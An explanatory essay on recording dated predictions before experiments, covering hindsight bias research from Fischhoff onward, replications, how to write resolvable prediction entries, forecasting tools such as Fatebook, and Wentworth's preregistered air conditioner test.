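# Writing Down Predictions Before Experiments

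## What a prediction recorded before an experiment does

Scientists usually have some idea of what an experiment will show. An advance prediction is that idea, written down and dated before the result comes in. People who learn a result tend to believe that they expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias, so a result that ought to change their minds can fail to do so. A written prediction counters this bias by preserving the earlier expectation, so that its author can compare it with what happened.

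Suppose two researchers, Ines and Tom, want a language model (a neural network trained to predict text, like the one behind ChatGPT) to answer medical questions better. They fine-tune it, which means they train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case 2,000 medical questions with their answers. They then test it on 500 new questions, and it gets 41% right, down from 58% on the same questions before fine-tuning.

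Ines frowns at the figure, and within a minute she has an explanation. Two thousand examples are too few; the model has memorised them and lost some of what it knew. Obvious, really. She starts the next run. Tom had written in his notebook that morning that accuracy would land between 65% and 75%, and that he was 80% sure. Ines's explanation is open to him too, and it may well be true, but he can't tell himself that he saw the result coming. He has to work out which of his beliefs about fine-tuning gave him the wrong range. (Had the model scored 70%, Ines would probably have found that obvious as well.)

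### The basic terms

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Ines's minute is an example if she would have guessed a rise when she started the run. Tom's note is an advance prediction, a statement of what an experiment will show, recorded before he sees the result. His "80% sure" is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone who holds ten unrelated claims at a credence of 80% should expect about eight to be true.

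A prediction with a range and a credence still needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, that decides whether the prediction came true. Tom's might be the share of the 500 new questions that the model answers correctly on its first try, at the last step of training. Without such a rule, a predictor who wants to have been right can often find some reading of the data on which he was, perhaps because the model reached 66% halfway through training or got 67% on the easier questions.

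A prediction log is a dated record of predictions, with probabilities, that its keeper later compares with results. It can be a spreadsheet with one row per experiment. The log needs many rows because a single miss at 80% means little, since one in five such predictions should fail. Fifteen misses in thirty predictions at 80% would mean that the keeper is much less reliable than they think.

Only Tom can check that his notebook entry came before the result. Preregistration addresses this with a public, time-stamped record of hypotheses and planned analyses, made before the researchers see the data. A psychologist comparing two treatments might file her hypothesis, the number of patients and the statistical test with a registry before she recruits anyone. A prediction market combines the expectations of many people. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated result occurs, so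 the price serves as a probability. If a contract that pays one dollar when the model scores above 65% trades at 70 cents, the price implies about a 70% chance of such a score.

Some of the AI researchers who predict the results of experiments work on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their behaviour. Others work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

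### Surprise as a gap

In learning from experiments, surprise is the gap between what a researcher expected and what happened. Measuring that gap requires a record of both. The result is saved in a file that anyone can reread, but an expectation that wasn't written down exists only in the researcher's memory. If a colleague asks her in the afternoon what she had expected that morning, her answer is a new estimate made with knowledge of the result, even if she is sincere.

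We can calculate how much the lost expectation matters. Suppose Tom started the day giving 80% to the hypothesis that training on medical questions makes a model better at them, and 20% to the hypothesis that training sets this small do more harm than good. He thought a score below the original 58% had only a 5% chance if training helps, but a 40% chance if small sets do harm. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, he multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The products are 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for "training helps" and 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 for "small sets do harm", so Tom's confidence that training helps falls from 80% to 33%.

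Suppose instead that Ines starts with the same beliefs but doesn't write them down. After seeing the 41%, it seems to her that she had always given a bad run about a 35% chance if training helps. Her products are 0.28 and 0.08, so her credence that training helps falls from 80% to 78%. She ignored no evidence and her arithmetic is correct, but she never held the 35% probability before the experiment.

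The example also shows that what Tom can learn from his note depends on what he wrote down. He can see from "Between 65% and 75%, 80% sure" that he missed, but he can't reconstruct the calculation because he didn't record what each hypothesis led him to expect. Hindsight can distort his memory of whatever he left out as easily as it can distort Ines's memory of her whole morning.

### Yudkowsky's rule

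Among rationalists, an online community of people who try to improve their own reasoning, the advice to write predictions down goes back to two posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, published on the blog Overcoming Bias in August 2007. In the earlier post, *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) writes that the test of a model, meaning any set of beliefs that yields expectations, is how much probability it assigned to the outcome that people then observed. Hindsight bias spoils this test because people think their model gave the outcome a higher probability than it did. Yudkowsky adds that warning people about the bias doesn't remove it, citing an experiment in which an instruction to avoid it made no difference to judgments of negligence. He concludes that people have to write their predictions down in advance. He takes the underlying argument from the psychologist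 Baruch Fischhoff, who wrote in 1982 that people who underestimate the surprises of the past put their hypotheses to "inordinately weak tests" and so find little reason to change them. Ines's two-point revision is an example of such a weak test.

The post also applies the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because an O-ring, a seal in one of its rockets, lost its flexibility in the cold. There had been signs of trouble with the O-rings that look decisive in hindsight, but the people in charge did not know which signs would matter. Yudkowsky argues that to prevent the accident, they would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time, which costs far more than fixing one seal. Similarly, a researcher who says "we should have seen it coming" is usually looking at one clue and overlooking many others that pointed elsewhere. Assigning probabilities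 beforehand guards against this to some extent, because they must add up to 100%, so giving more to one outcome leaves less for the rest.

One reader of *Hindsight bias* asked in the comments whether this is a bias, since the outcome is evidence and it seems rational to think it more likely after learning of it. Another reader answered that it is fine to revise one's view of what tends to happen in similar situations, but a mistake to conclude that the outcome should have been obvious to someone who lacked the evidence. This seems right. Ines should now expect more failures from small training sets, without believing that she expected today's.

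Another commenter raised an objection that is harder to answer. He or she accepted that written predictions help most where hindsight bias is worst, but pointed out that nobody can easily tell in advance where that will be. The cases that make the advice look good were also picked out afterwards. An unbiased estimate of the practice's value would require comparing people who write predictions down with people who don't, on tasks chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Neither of Yudkowsky's posts reports such a comparison. They make a good case that memory is a poor record of what people expected, but leave open how much a better record improves anyone's research.

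### Lazarsfeld's soldiers

The later post, Yudkowsky's *Hindsight Devalues Science* (2007), turns from disasters to scientific findings, and its main exhibit is a trick almost sixty years older. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a study of American troops in the Second World War. The book drew on the attitudes of more than half a million soldiers, whom the War Department's Research Branch had surveyed. Lazarsfeld set out some findings of the kind that make people wonder why anyone paid for the research. Each comes with an explanation that almost suggests itself:

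- Better-educated men had more psychological trouble than less educated men. (Intellectuals are not ready for the stress of battle.)
- Men from the country were in better spirits than men from the city. (They already knew hard labour and rough living.)
- Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea Islands. (They grew up in hot weather.)
- White privates were keener than Black privates to become non-commissioned officers. (Years of oppression wear down ambition.)
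- Black soldiers from the South preferred Southern white officers to Northern ones. (Southern officers had more experience of dealing with them.)
- Soldiers were more eager to go home during the fighting than after it. (During the fighting they might die.)

Lazarsfeld then told his readers that the survey had found the opposite of every statement. Poorly educated soldiers were more neurotic than educated ones, and city men adjusted better than country men, according to *The Anti-Predictor*, Scientific American's interview with the sociologist Duncan Watts. The true results are no harder to explain than the false ones. For example, one could say that city men did better in the army because they were already used to crowds, rules and strangers.

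"Direct opposite" is a little too strong. *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer*, a teaching page by Grogan-Kaylor, reproduces some of Lazarsfeld's own wording, including that Southerners showed "no greater ability" to adjust to the heat of the islands. That is an absence of difference, not a reversal. More importantly, Lazarsfeld chose the items, so the list can't show how often findings run against common sense. His readers also had good reason to trust a scholar summarising a survey, and believing a false report from a reliable source is no sign of hindsight bias. Nor did anyone record what those readers would have guessed without being told. The trick does show that false statements can feel obvious about as easily as true ones, so the feeling that a finding is obvious is poor evidence that one would have predicted it.

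Yudkowsky describes a 1983 study in which Daphna Baratz showed college students pairs of supposed findings, one true and the other its opposite. One pair concerned whether people spend a larger share of their income in good times or in a recession. The students rated either version as what they would have predicted. Education Week's *Column One* (1991) reports that N.L. Gage, an education researcher at Stanford, cited two studies with the same result when he defended his field against the charge that it restates the obvious.

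In Partisan Review (1949), the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. called most of the book on the soldier research "a ponderous demonstration" of familiar facts. His examples were results from the book: new recruits dislike their sergeants and corporals, front-line troops resent the men in the rear, combat troops are more anxious than other soldiers, and married privates worry more than single ones about their families at home. Yudkowsky's post quotes Schlesinger's dismissal of the research and follows it, after the words "For example", with five of the reversed findings, which wrongly implies that he had been taken in by them. Schlesinger may have been right that anybody could have guessed the results he listed, since some findings are unsurprising. But he had already read them when he judged them obvious, and so had everyone who might have disagreed with him. A list of guesses made before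 he opened the book would have settled the matter, quite possibly in his favour.

Findings in some subjects seem more likely than others to strike people as obvious. Watts told Scientific American that when people took him for a mathematician, they found his research fascinating and wondered how he worked it out. A few years later he described the same work in terms of how people behave, and they said it sounded kind of obvious. He thinks this is because electrons strike people as strange, while accounts of human behaviour always seem trivial. Yudkowsky argues instead, in *Hindsight Devalues Science*, that people miss the surprise in any discovery they understand, so someone who knows physics will underrate the surprises in physics news too. The two views are compatible if a result seems obvious when people already have an explanation for it. Everyone has explanations for human behaviour,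 and physicists also have them for particles. Neither man tested this, but if it is right, researchers are the most likely to miss the surprises in their own experiments, because they can explain an odd result faster than anyone else.

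## How knowing a result makes it seem expected

Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing a result changes what people think they expected, which Lazarsfeld's trick can't do. In his doctoral research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in the early 1970s, he gave the same description of an event to people who knew how it had ended and to people who didn't, and compared the probabilities they wrote down. Researchers have since found hindsight bias in judgments of labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnoses. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, put the number of papers on the subject at more than 800.

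### One war with four endings

For the experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff had students read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage describes the war that Britain began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, while the older British commanders knew only warfare on the plains. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported one of four possible outcomes, a different one for each group. The British won, so three of these groups were told a false outcome. All the students then gave the four outcomes probabilities that added up to 100%.

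With twenty English-speaking students in each group, the average probabilities were:

| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. He made 24 comparisons, and the probability students gave the reported outcome rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. The endings also changed which facts students thought had mattered. One line of the passage says that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8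 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

Fischhoff granted that an outcome is evidence, which could justify some of the rise. A reader of Yudkowsky's post raised the same objection. So Fischhoff asked 80 students in another class to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The objection doesn't apply to these students, because they were told to disregard what they knew, but their answers still rose by an average of 9.2 points. Students also overestimated how likely the ending had seemed to other people. When Fischhoff asked 94 students to guess the answers of others who did not know the ending, those who had read an ending gave it 8.7 points more than classmates who had not.

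A weakness of the 9.2-point figure is that Fischhoff compared that class with the uninformed groups from his earlier experiment, some of them at a different university, rather than randomly dividing one class. The guesses about other students don't have this problem, because both sides of the comparison came from one class.

### Predictions people had made themselves

A student who says what she would have thought about the Gurkhas can't misremember her prediction, because she never made one. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) studied people who had made predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students at two Israeli universities estimated the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing to a joint space programme. Weeks or months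 after the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, reconstructing any they had forgotten, and then to mark which events they believed had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students erred mostly by recalling higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% among those who answered after two weeks and 84% among those who answered after three to six months. The tendency was much weaker for events that had not happened. Only 57% of students mostly recalled probabilities that were too low, which is close to what chance would produce.

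As a result, the students lost track of how often they had been surprised. They believed that a tenth of the outcomes they had originally given no chance had happened. But going by the probabilities they recalled, hardly anything they had thought less than 30% likely had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50%. He resolves to prepare next time for anything with a 50% chance, so he is unprepared again when the next event he puts at 30% happens.

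### Results of scientific experiments

Because experiments can be repeated, unlike wars and state visits, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) were able to build a sharper test in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*. They also had a practical worry, because psychologists were under pressure to show that their research told people something new. Critics could dismiss a study by claiming that anyone could have predicted its result, much as Schlesinger had dismissed the work on soldiers.

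In experiments on hindsight, people read how a scientific study was designed. The hindsight group also learned the study's result, while the foresight group only imagined that it had come out a particular way. Both groups then judged how surprising that result was and how likely it was to appear again if someone repeated the study. The people who knew the result found it less surprising than those who imagined it, and they were more confident that it would replicate.

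Asking about replication answers the objection that people who know an outcome should find it more likely because the outcome is evidence. Suppose we ask Tom, before his fine-tuning run, "If accuracy falls, how likely is it to fall again when you train on a fresh set of 2,000 examples?" He says 60%. Ines, who has already seen accuracy fall, answers the same question with 80%. Tom was asked to assume the same fall that Ines saw, so learning from the result can't explain her extra 20 points. The error also concerns the future. Someone who is too sure that a result would recur has less reason to repeat the experiment, and so is less likely to discover that it was a fluke.

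A real result seems to persuade people more than an imagined one partly because people who know what happened stop picturing the alternative. Slovic and Fischhoff asked some of the people who knew the result to explain how the study could have come out the opposite way. This narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) found a larger gap when both groups had thought about a single outcome than when both had thought about two opposite ones.

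Explaining a result can make it seem even more expected. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Wong had people read about twelve studies of teaching methods, with either the true result or its opposite, with or without an explanation. People who got an explanation rated the result as more obvious. Lazarsfeld's remarks in brackets about intellectuals and hard-living country men may have had the same effect on his readers.

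### What the replications found

Many classic psychology findings have failed to replicate, so the original numbers need checking. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran what they call very close replications of two of these experiments. With 890 people, they repeated the version in which Fischhoff told students to answer as if they did not know the ending. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the average effect as d = 0.60. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, which describe how much individual answers vary. At 0.60, a typical person who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than about 73% of those who didn't. Chen and colleagues also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment, on scientific results,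 with 608 people. FORRT gives the average effect for that replication as d = 0.40, which puts the typical informed person above about 66% of the uninformed.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, got a different answer. They gave Fischhoff's "answer as if you did not know" task to 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew an outcome and those who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was d = 0.12. They give a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly lopsided around 0.12 and may contain a misprint. Taken at face value it excludes zero, so the data suggest a small bias more than none. The sample is not to blame for the failure. If the researchers split it evenly into five groups, as in Fischhoff's design, an effect of 0.60 would almost certainly have shown up. (The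 atlas lists another failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, but its title is so similar that it may belong to the same project.)

Munnich and colleagues tested for hindsight bias about scientific findings, first with 112 online workers and then with 166 psychology students. Participants read about four real studies, including one on whether early exposure to television is associated with delayed language. One group learned the results, another learned the results with an explanation, and a third was not told them. Among the online workers, the group that did not know the results gave the highest average ratings of surprise for all four studies, as hindsight bias would predict, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the results were to replicate. Among the students, the only significant difference was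 in ratings of how likely one of the four results was to replicate.

This is weaker evidence against Slovic and Fischhoff than it seems, because the designs differed. Before giving any ratings, every participant in the 2023 experiments had to explain how the study could have come out the other way, an exercise that had reduced the bias in 1977. The participants who did not know the result had also just explained why it might have happened, which probably made it seem more likely to them. Both steps bring the groups' ratings closer together. The groups were also small, at roughly 37 and 55 people each, so an effect of 0.40 would fail to show on any single study about half the time. Munnich and colleagues suspect that explaining the alternative removed the bias, and they planned to test this by asking about one outcome only.

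The two attempts at Fischhoff's task are harder to reconcile, because they used the same basic design and got effects of 0.60 and 0.12. The bias in judging unfamiliar events is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the people or the materials in ways nobody has identified. For scientific results, the evidence for the bias comes from the original work and one large, close replication, and it applies to people who consider only the result they were given.

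None of these participants was judging their own experiment, but the usual argument for recording predictions assumes that scientists misjudge their own expectations in the same way. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 that people had taken this for granted until it became "part of the Open Science folklore". The Nixon study comes closest to a scientist's situation because its students misremembered predictions they had made, though they had no stake in the trips and no theory to defend.

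### Three things that hindsight distorts

Psychologists now distinguish three forms of the bias. One is distorted memory, in which people recall a prediction as closer to the outcome than it was, as in the Nixon study. This also happens with estimates of quantities. *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise After the Event* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) describes people who learned that the Eiffel Tower is 300 metres high and then remembered their earlier guesses as closer to 300 than they had been. The other two forms are inevitability, the conviction that past events were bound to happen as they did, and foreseeability, a person's sense that they could have predicted the outcome (Yakoubian and Spaniol, 2024).

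Ines could make all three mistakes about her fine-tuned model. She might remember having expected a score of about 50%. She might think that 2,000 examples were always going to spoil the model, or that any competent researcher would have known this in the morning. People can also hold one of these beliefs without the others. Blank and Nestler wrote in 2006 about people who, looking back, saw the outcome of Leipzig's Olympic bid as both inevitable and unforeseeable.

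A written prediction helps with some of these more than others. Tom's note corrects his memory outright. It is also decent evidence that he couldn't have foreseen a score of 41%, since he tried to predict the score and wrote down 65% to 75%. But it doesn't show whether the fall was inevitable. Perhaps training sets of that size always cause such a fall, and nobody had noticed.

The forms probably have different causes, and Blank, Musch and Pohl say that no single theory covers them all. Fischhoff's explanation is that people immediately fit a result in with everything else they know. They give more weight to facts that agree with it and discount or reinterpret facts that don't, so naturally that they don't notice. In *Hindsight: Thinking Backward?* (1974), Fischhoff describes a student who had read that the Gurkhas won and who gave their victory a high probability. She justified this by pointing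 out that the British had also lost to the United States in the War of 1812. When people later try to recover their earlier view, they start from their present one and adjust too little. Fischhoff compares reasoning backward from an outcome to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one might have got lost.

Researchers disagree about how memory of the original judgment becomes distorted. The new information may damage the memory itself, or it may leave the memory intact and bias the guess people make when they can't retrieve it. Motives can also play a part, since people like to look competent and can find it comforting to think that a disappointing result was bound to happen. Not everyone gets this comfort. *Hindsight bias in depression* reports experiments in which people with more depressive symptoms judged imagined bad outcomes, but not good ones, to be more foreseeable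 as well as more inevitable.

Some psychologists think that hindsight bias is a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* builds on 2023 work in which Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur had people estimate values for a set of objects. Participants' memories of their estimates shifted toward the true values even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind, and their estimates for new objects improved. If the same updating produces both effects, trying to prevent that updating would be foolish.

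### When the result is a shock

Fischhoff's early experiments suggest that even a very surprising result seems more expected once people know it. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), he asked trivia questions with two possible answers, some of them deliberately deceptive. One was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese (he was Chinese). People who had not seen the answer gave "Chinese" a 13% chance on average. Those who answered first and saw the solution afterwards remembered having given it about 25%. Those who saw the solution from the start believed they would have given it 32%. Across the questions, the bias was largest for the least expected answers.

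Mazursky and Ofir reported in 1990 that a very surprising outcome can reverse hindsight bias, so that people say they could never have expected it. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe the effects of surprise as quite complex and note that studies of them conflict. The psychologist Mark Pezzo has suggested an explanation that would reconcile the studies, in which surprise makes people look for a reason for the outcome. The outcome comes to seem predictable if they find one, and they stay surprised if they don't. Fischhoff's example of a fact that nobody thinks they knew all along is the Estonian word for "perch", which is unrelated to anything most people know.

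If Pezzo is right, a notebook matters most for surprises that are easy to explain, like the one Ines found. A result that baffles a researcher for a week will hold her attention even without a notebook.

### Warnings, alternatives and written records

Telling people about the bias has done little to reduce it. Fischhoff showed 109 people trivia questions with the answers marked and asked them to respond as they would have without seeing the answers. People who had not seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 53%. The average was 62% for those who saw the answers and got no special advice, and also 62% for those urged to work as hard as possible. A third group got a full description of the bias with a worked example, and advice to think about how the wrong answer might have fitted in. Their average was 63%. Later warnings have also had only limited success, according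 to Blank, Musch and Pohl.

People can easily agree with advice to think about the wrong answer and then ignore it. Slovic and Fischhoff got a better result by making people explain the opposite outcome. Similarly, Arkes and colleagues found in 1988 that neuropsychologists were less prone to hindsight bias if they first had to write down a reason for each of several possible diagnoses. Asking for more reasons can backfire, though. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sanna and colleagues asked people to list either two or ten thoughts about an outcome of the Gurkha war that had not happened. People asked for two came to see that outcome as more likely, while those asked for ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome was far-fetched.

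These exercises can make a person less certain after the fact, but she can't use them to recover what she believed beforehand. Fischhoff proposed two ways of finding out in *Hindsight: Thinking Backward?*. He discusses an Oregon prison warden who had let a murderer out on an overnight pass. The prisoner, until then a model inmate, absconded, and a newspaper decided that his record plainly showed he could not be trusted. Fischhoff suggested disguising the case and sending it to other wardens to see whether they would issue the pass. Ines could do the same by describing her training run to a colleague who hasn't seen the score. Fischhoff also suggested keeping a written record of one's predictions and the reasons for them, and checking it against what happens.

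He offered this advice without testing it, but his trivia experiments show why it should work for memory. When asked straight away, people correctly recalled more than 90% of their answers, and knowing the solutions made little difference. In another experiment, people who had seen the solutions remembered only 53% of their probabilities exactly after about an hour. In 72% of the cases where they misremembered, they recalled giving the correct answer a higher probability than they had. The bias arises when people reconstruct what they have forgotten, which they don't have to do if they can read their own note.

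The students in the Nixon study had all written down a full set of probabilities, but they had to recall them from memory because the researchers had the questionnaires. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions before the trips what they would have said. Of these, 69% erred mostly upward on events they believed had happened, compared with 74% of those who had made predictions. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to judge the students who had made no predictions against other people's predictions, but it gives no sign that writing down a probability helps people remember it accurately. Tom would have to open his notebook even when the result seemed too obvious to need checking.

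## How to write a prediction that a result can contradict

Rereading a prediction after an experiment helps only if the result could have contradicted it. Suppose Ines starts writing predictions too, and her first one is "The probe should work." A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a neural network computes internally, to test whether they contain some piece of information. Ines hopes to use one to predict which medical questions her fine-tuned model will get right, so that she can flag its doubtful answers.

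Ines's probe sorts 62% of the questions correctly, and she is pleased that it beats a coin toss. But the model gets only 41% of the questions right, so marking every answer as wrong would score 59% without a probe. Her note is consistent with the probe having worked and with it having failed, and the same would be true if it had scored 55% or 75%.

### The parts of an entry

She could have written this instead:

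| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a probe on layer 12 (one stage of the model's computation) tell which questions the model will answer correctly? |
| Resolution criterion | Yes if the probe, trained on 300 of the 500 test questions, sorts at least 70% of the other 200 correctly. I draw the split at random today. Void if the model itself gets fewer than 35% or more than 47% of the 200 right. |
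| Credence and range | 65% for yes. Best guess 73%, and 80% sure of 62% to 80%. |
| Reason | The model's wrong answers vary more from one try to the next, so it may carry some signal of its own doubt. If it carries none, I expect 56% to 63%. |
| Date | 9 March, 10:15, before training the probe. |
| Already known | The model's 41% score. A quick probe on layer 6 scored 61% last week. |
| If it fails | Give up on flagging answers with a probe, and ask the model how confident it is. |

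"Work" could have meant that the probe beat a coin flip, beat the 59% baseline, or was accurate enough to use. Ines needs to know the last of these, so she wrote her question and criterion about that. A good way to check a criterion is to ask whether a colleague with only the entry and the results file would reach the same verdict as its author. Ines included the void condition because an unusual split would change the 59% baseline, and she can check for one before she looks at the probe's score. "Void if something seems off with the data" would be useless, because people tend to find fault with data when the results disappoint them.

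The 65% has to cover everything that must go right, including the measurement, which is easy to forget. If Ines is 80% sure that the model carries a signal of its doubt, and 80% sure that this probe would find such a signal, she should put the probability of a yes at about 64%.

When she gives her reason, she also writes down the range she expects if she is wrong. Tom's note about fine-tuning didn't include this, so he couldn't work out how much his missed prediction should change his mind. Because she wrote down this second range, a score of 62% counts against the idea that the model carries a signal, even though it falls just inside her 80% range.

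The date matters most when people change their minds. A revised credence should go on a new line with its own date, and the old one should stay in place. The entry should also include what the author already knows, because a forecast of 62% is less impressive from someone who saw a result of 61% last week.

People are most likely to skip the last row. If Ines can't name anything she would do differently after a failure, either the experiment isn't worth running or she has predicted the wrong quantity. People are unlikely to fill in all seven rows for a ten-minute run, so a sentence with a number, a criterion and a credence is probably enough there.

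### One threshold, several, or a distribution

A yes/no question suits an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a training run crashing, or a decision that depends on a single cutoff. However, the answer doesn't show the size of a miss. Ines's probe would fail at either 69% or 50%, but she would look for a slightly better probe after the first result and end the project after the second.

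Using several thresholds keeps some of that information with little extra work. Ines might give 93% to a score of at least 60%, 83% to at least 65%, 65% to at least 70%, 38% to at least 75% and 10% to at least 80%. Her credences have to fall as the threshold rises, which catches some careless guesses. The same method works for dates, with thresholds such as an hour, a day and a week. But one experiment settles all five of her predictions, so a single lucky result can look like five successes when she later checks how reliable her credences are.

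A full distribution spreads probability over every possible result. It takes the most work, but is worth it when the size of an effect matters or when two people disagree about it. It can also show beliefs that a best guess with a range would hide. Suppose Ines thinks the probe will either find a strong signal and score near 78%, or find nothing and score near 59%. Her best guess might then be 70%, a score she considers unlikely.

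### Where to keep the log

A spreadsheet can hold all of this, but someone has to remember to check it. Websites for logging predictions send reminders and do the calculations. Bellroy's *PredictionBook*, the older of the two best-known sites, let users record how sure they were of each prediction and check whether about 60% of the predictions they were 60% sure of came true.

PredictionBook is a poor place to start a log now. In July 2023 the developer of a newer site, Fatebook, posted a message to PredictionBook's maintainers (adam-binks, 2023, *Notice of related project*). The head of the team that ran PredictionBook replied that he had few developers left who could keep its software up to date. He urged users to move to Fatebook and hoped to make the old site read-only. The company archived PredictionBook's code on 10 January 2024.

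Fatebook is made by Sage, a charity that builds forecasting tools, according to the site's *About* page. A user types a prediction and a credence, and later gets an email reminder to mark the prediction yes, no or ambiguous. According to *Introducing Fatebook*, entries are private unless the user shares them, and the site keeps a running score and a chart of how often predictions at each credence came true. It also works inside the chat program Slack. One commenter on *Introducing Fatebook*, whose team studied the inner workings of neural networks, had found PredictionBook clunky and added Fatebook to the team's Slack. Another user complained that its Slack entries take up too much room when a discussion calls for three predictions on the same question. PredictionBook users can import their old entries, according to *Fatebook*, the site's announcement on another forum. Open Philanthropy's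 *Sage Software Tools for Forecasting* records a $550,000 grant to Sage to develop and maintain forecasting tools.

Some people use Manifold, a site where users bet virtual points on one another's questions. A Manifold employee recommended it in *What are good alternatives to Predictionbook for personal prediction tracking?*, but the person asking mainly wanted somewhere private.

None of these sites can fix a vague question. Fatebook users can reasonably resolve a question as "ambiguous" when its criterion turns out to have a gap, but they can also easily use that option to avoid recording a wrong prediction.

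### The air conditioner test

In 2022 two alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, argued about a portable air conditioner. Wentworth had complained that the top-rated new model on Amazon had a serious flaw that nobody fixed because buyers didn't notice it. He took this as a small example of how he expects the world to handle AI, with fatal problems left unfixed because most people never notice them. Christiano thought the flaw was real but much smaller than Wentworth claimed.

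The model has a single hose. It takes in air from the room, moves heat from one part of that air to the other, and blows the hot part out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks in to replace it. A two-hose unit draws outdoor air in through one hose and sends it back out, hotter, through the other, so it doesn't pull warm air into the house.

Wentworth owned a one-hose unit and planned to attach a second hose made of cardboard. His plan, *Preregistration* (2022), has nearly every part of a good entry:

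- He would run the unit in a closed bedroom on a day of at least 80°F, with and without the second hose, until the temperature settled. The measure was the gap between outdoors and the average of nine points in the room.
- He predicted that the gap would be at least 50% larger with two hoses. His credence had started at 80%, and he raised it to about 90% after finding what he saw as a flaw in the official efficiency ratings. His median was a gap twice as large.
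- If the unit reached its target temperature and switched itself off, the test would be void and he would repeat it on a hotter day.
- If even an example he had picked himself turned out to be wrong, that would be real evidence against his view of the world. In a comment he named one policy he would then favour more, making AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause.

He also gave his reason, a rough model in which the air in a room with a one-hose unit is an equal mix of cold air from the unit and warm air from outside. In that model, the room settles halfway between the two temperatures, so shutting out the warm air would double the cooling. He said that he had watched the unit running and that one of his assumptions was suspect.

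Christiano reasoned from the heat that each bit of air carries. Air leaving through the hose takes out heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The same amount of outdoor air comes in and brings back heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. The share of the cooling that a one-hose unit wastes is therefore

(outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside)

Christiano guessed that the exhaust would be at 130°F. With 90°F outside and 80°F inside, that gives a loss of 10/50, or 20%. His overall estimate was a loss of 25% to 30%. Wentworth at first reported that Christiano expected the temperature gap to be about 20% larger with two hoses. Christiano corrected this in the comments, because a unit that loses 25% to 30% of its cooling has to improve by 33% to 43% to recover it. Readers could trust this correction only because Wentworth had posted the plan before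 the result.

The 50% threshold separated the two men's predictions poorly. A gap 52% larger would have made Wentworth right, even though 52% is much closer to Christiano's range than to Wentworth's median. If each had given a probability distribution, it would have been clear whose view a given result favoured. Christiano had also written that his figure would reach 50% if the unit were cooling a room from 80°F to 60°F.

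### Ten per cent and nineteen per cent

Wentworth published *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* in June 2022. With the fan on low, the room was 20.6°F cooler than outdoors with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a gain of 10%. With the fan on high, the gaps were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a gain of 19%. He opened by admitting that his main prediction was wrong, and so were Christiano's numbers. Christiano would have expected a gain of 50% at a gap of 20 degrees, which is close to the gaps measured, so he missed by more than his headline range suggests.

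Wentworth had also measured the room with the air conditioner off, which was not part of his published plan. The room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors, and it did not come close to the outdoor temperature within an hour. Either the room was changing temperature very slowly, or cooler rooms next to it were keeping it cool. Wentworth thought the neighbouring rooms mattered more, but he wasn't confident.

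Either way, most of the gap he had chosen to measure had little to do with the hoses. Suppose a room sits 13°F below the outdoor temperature on its own, and cools by a further 5°F with one hose or 10°F with two. The second hose doubles the cooling, but the registered gap grows by only 28%, from 18°F to 23°F.

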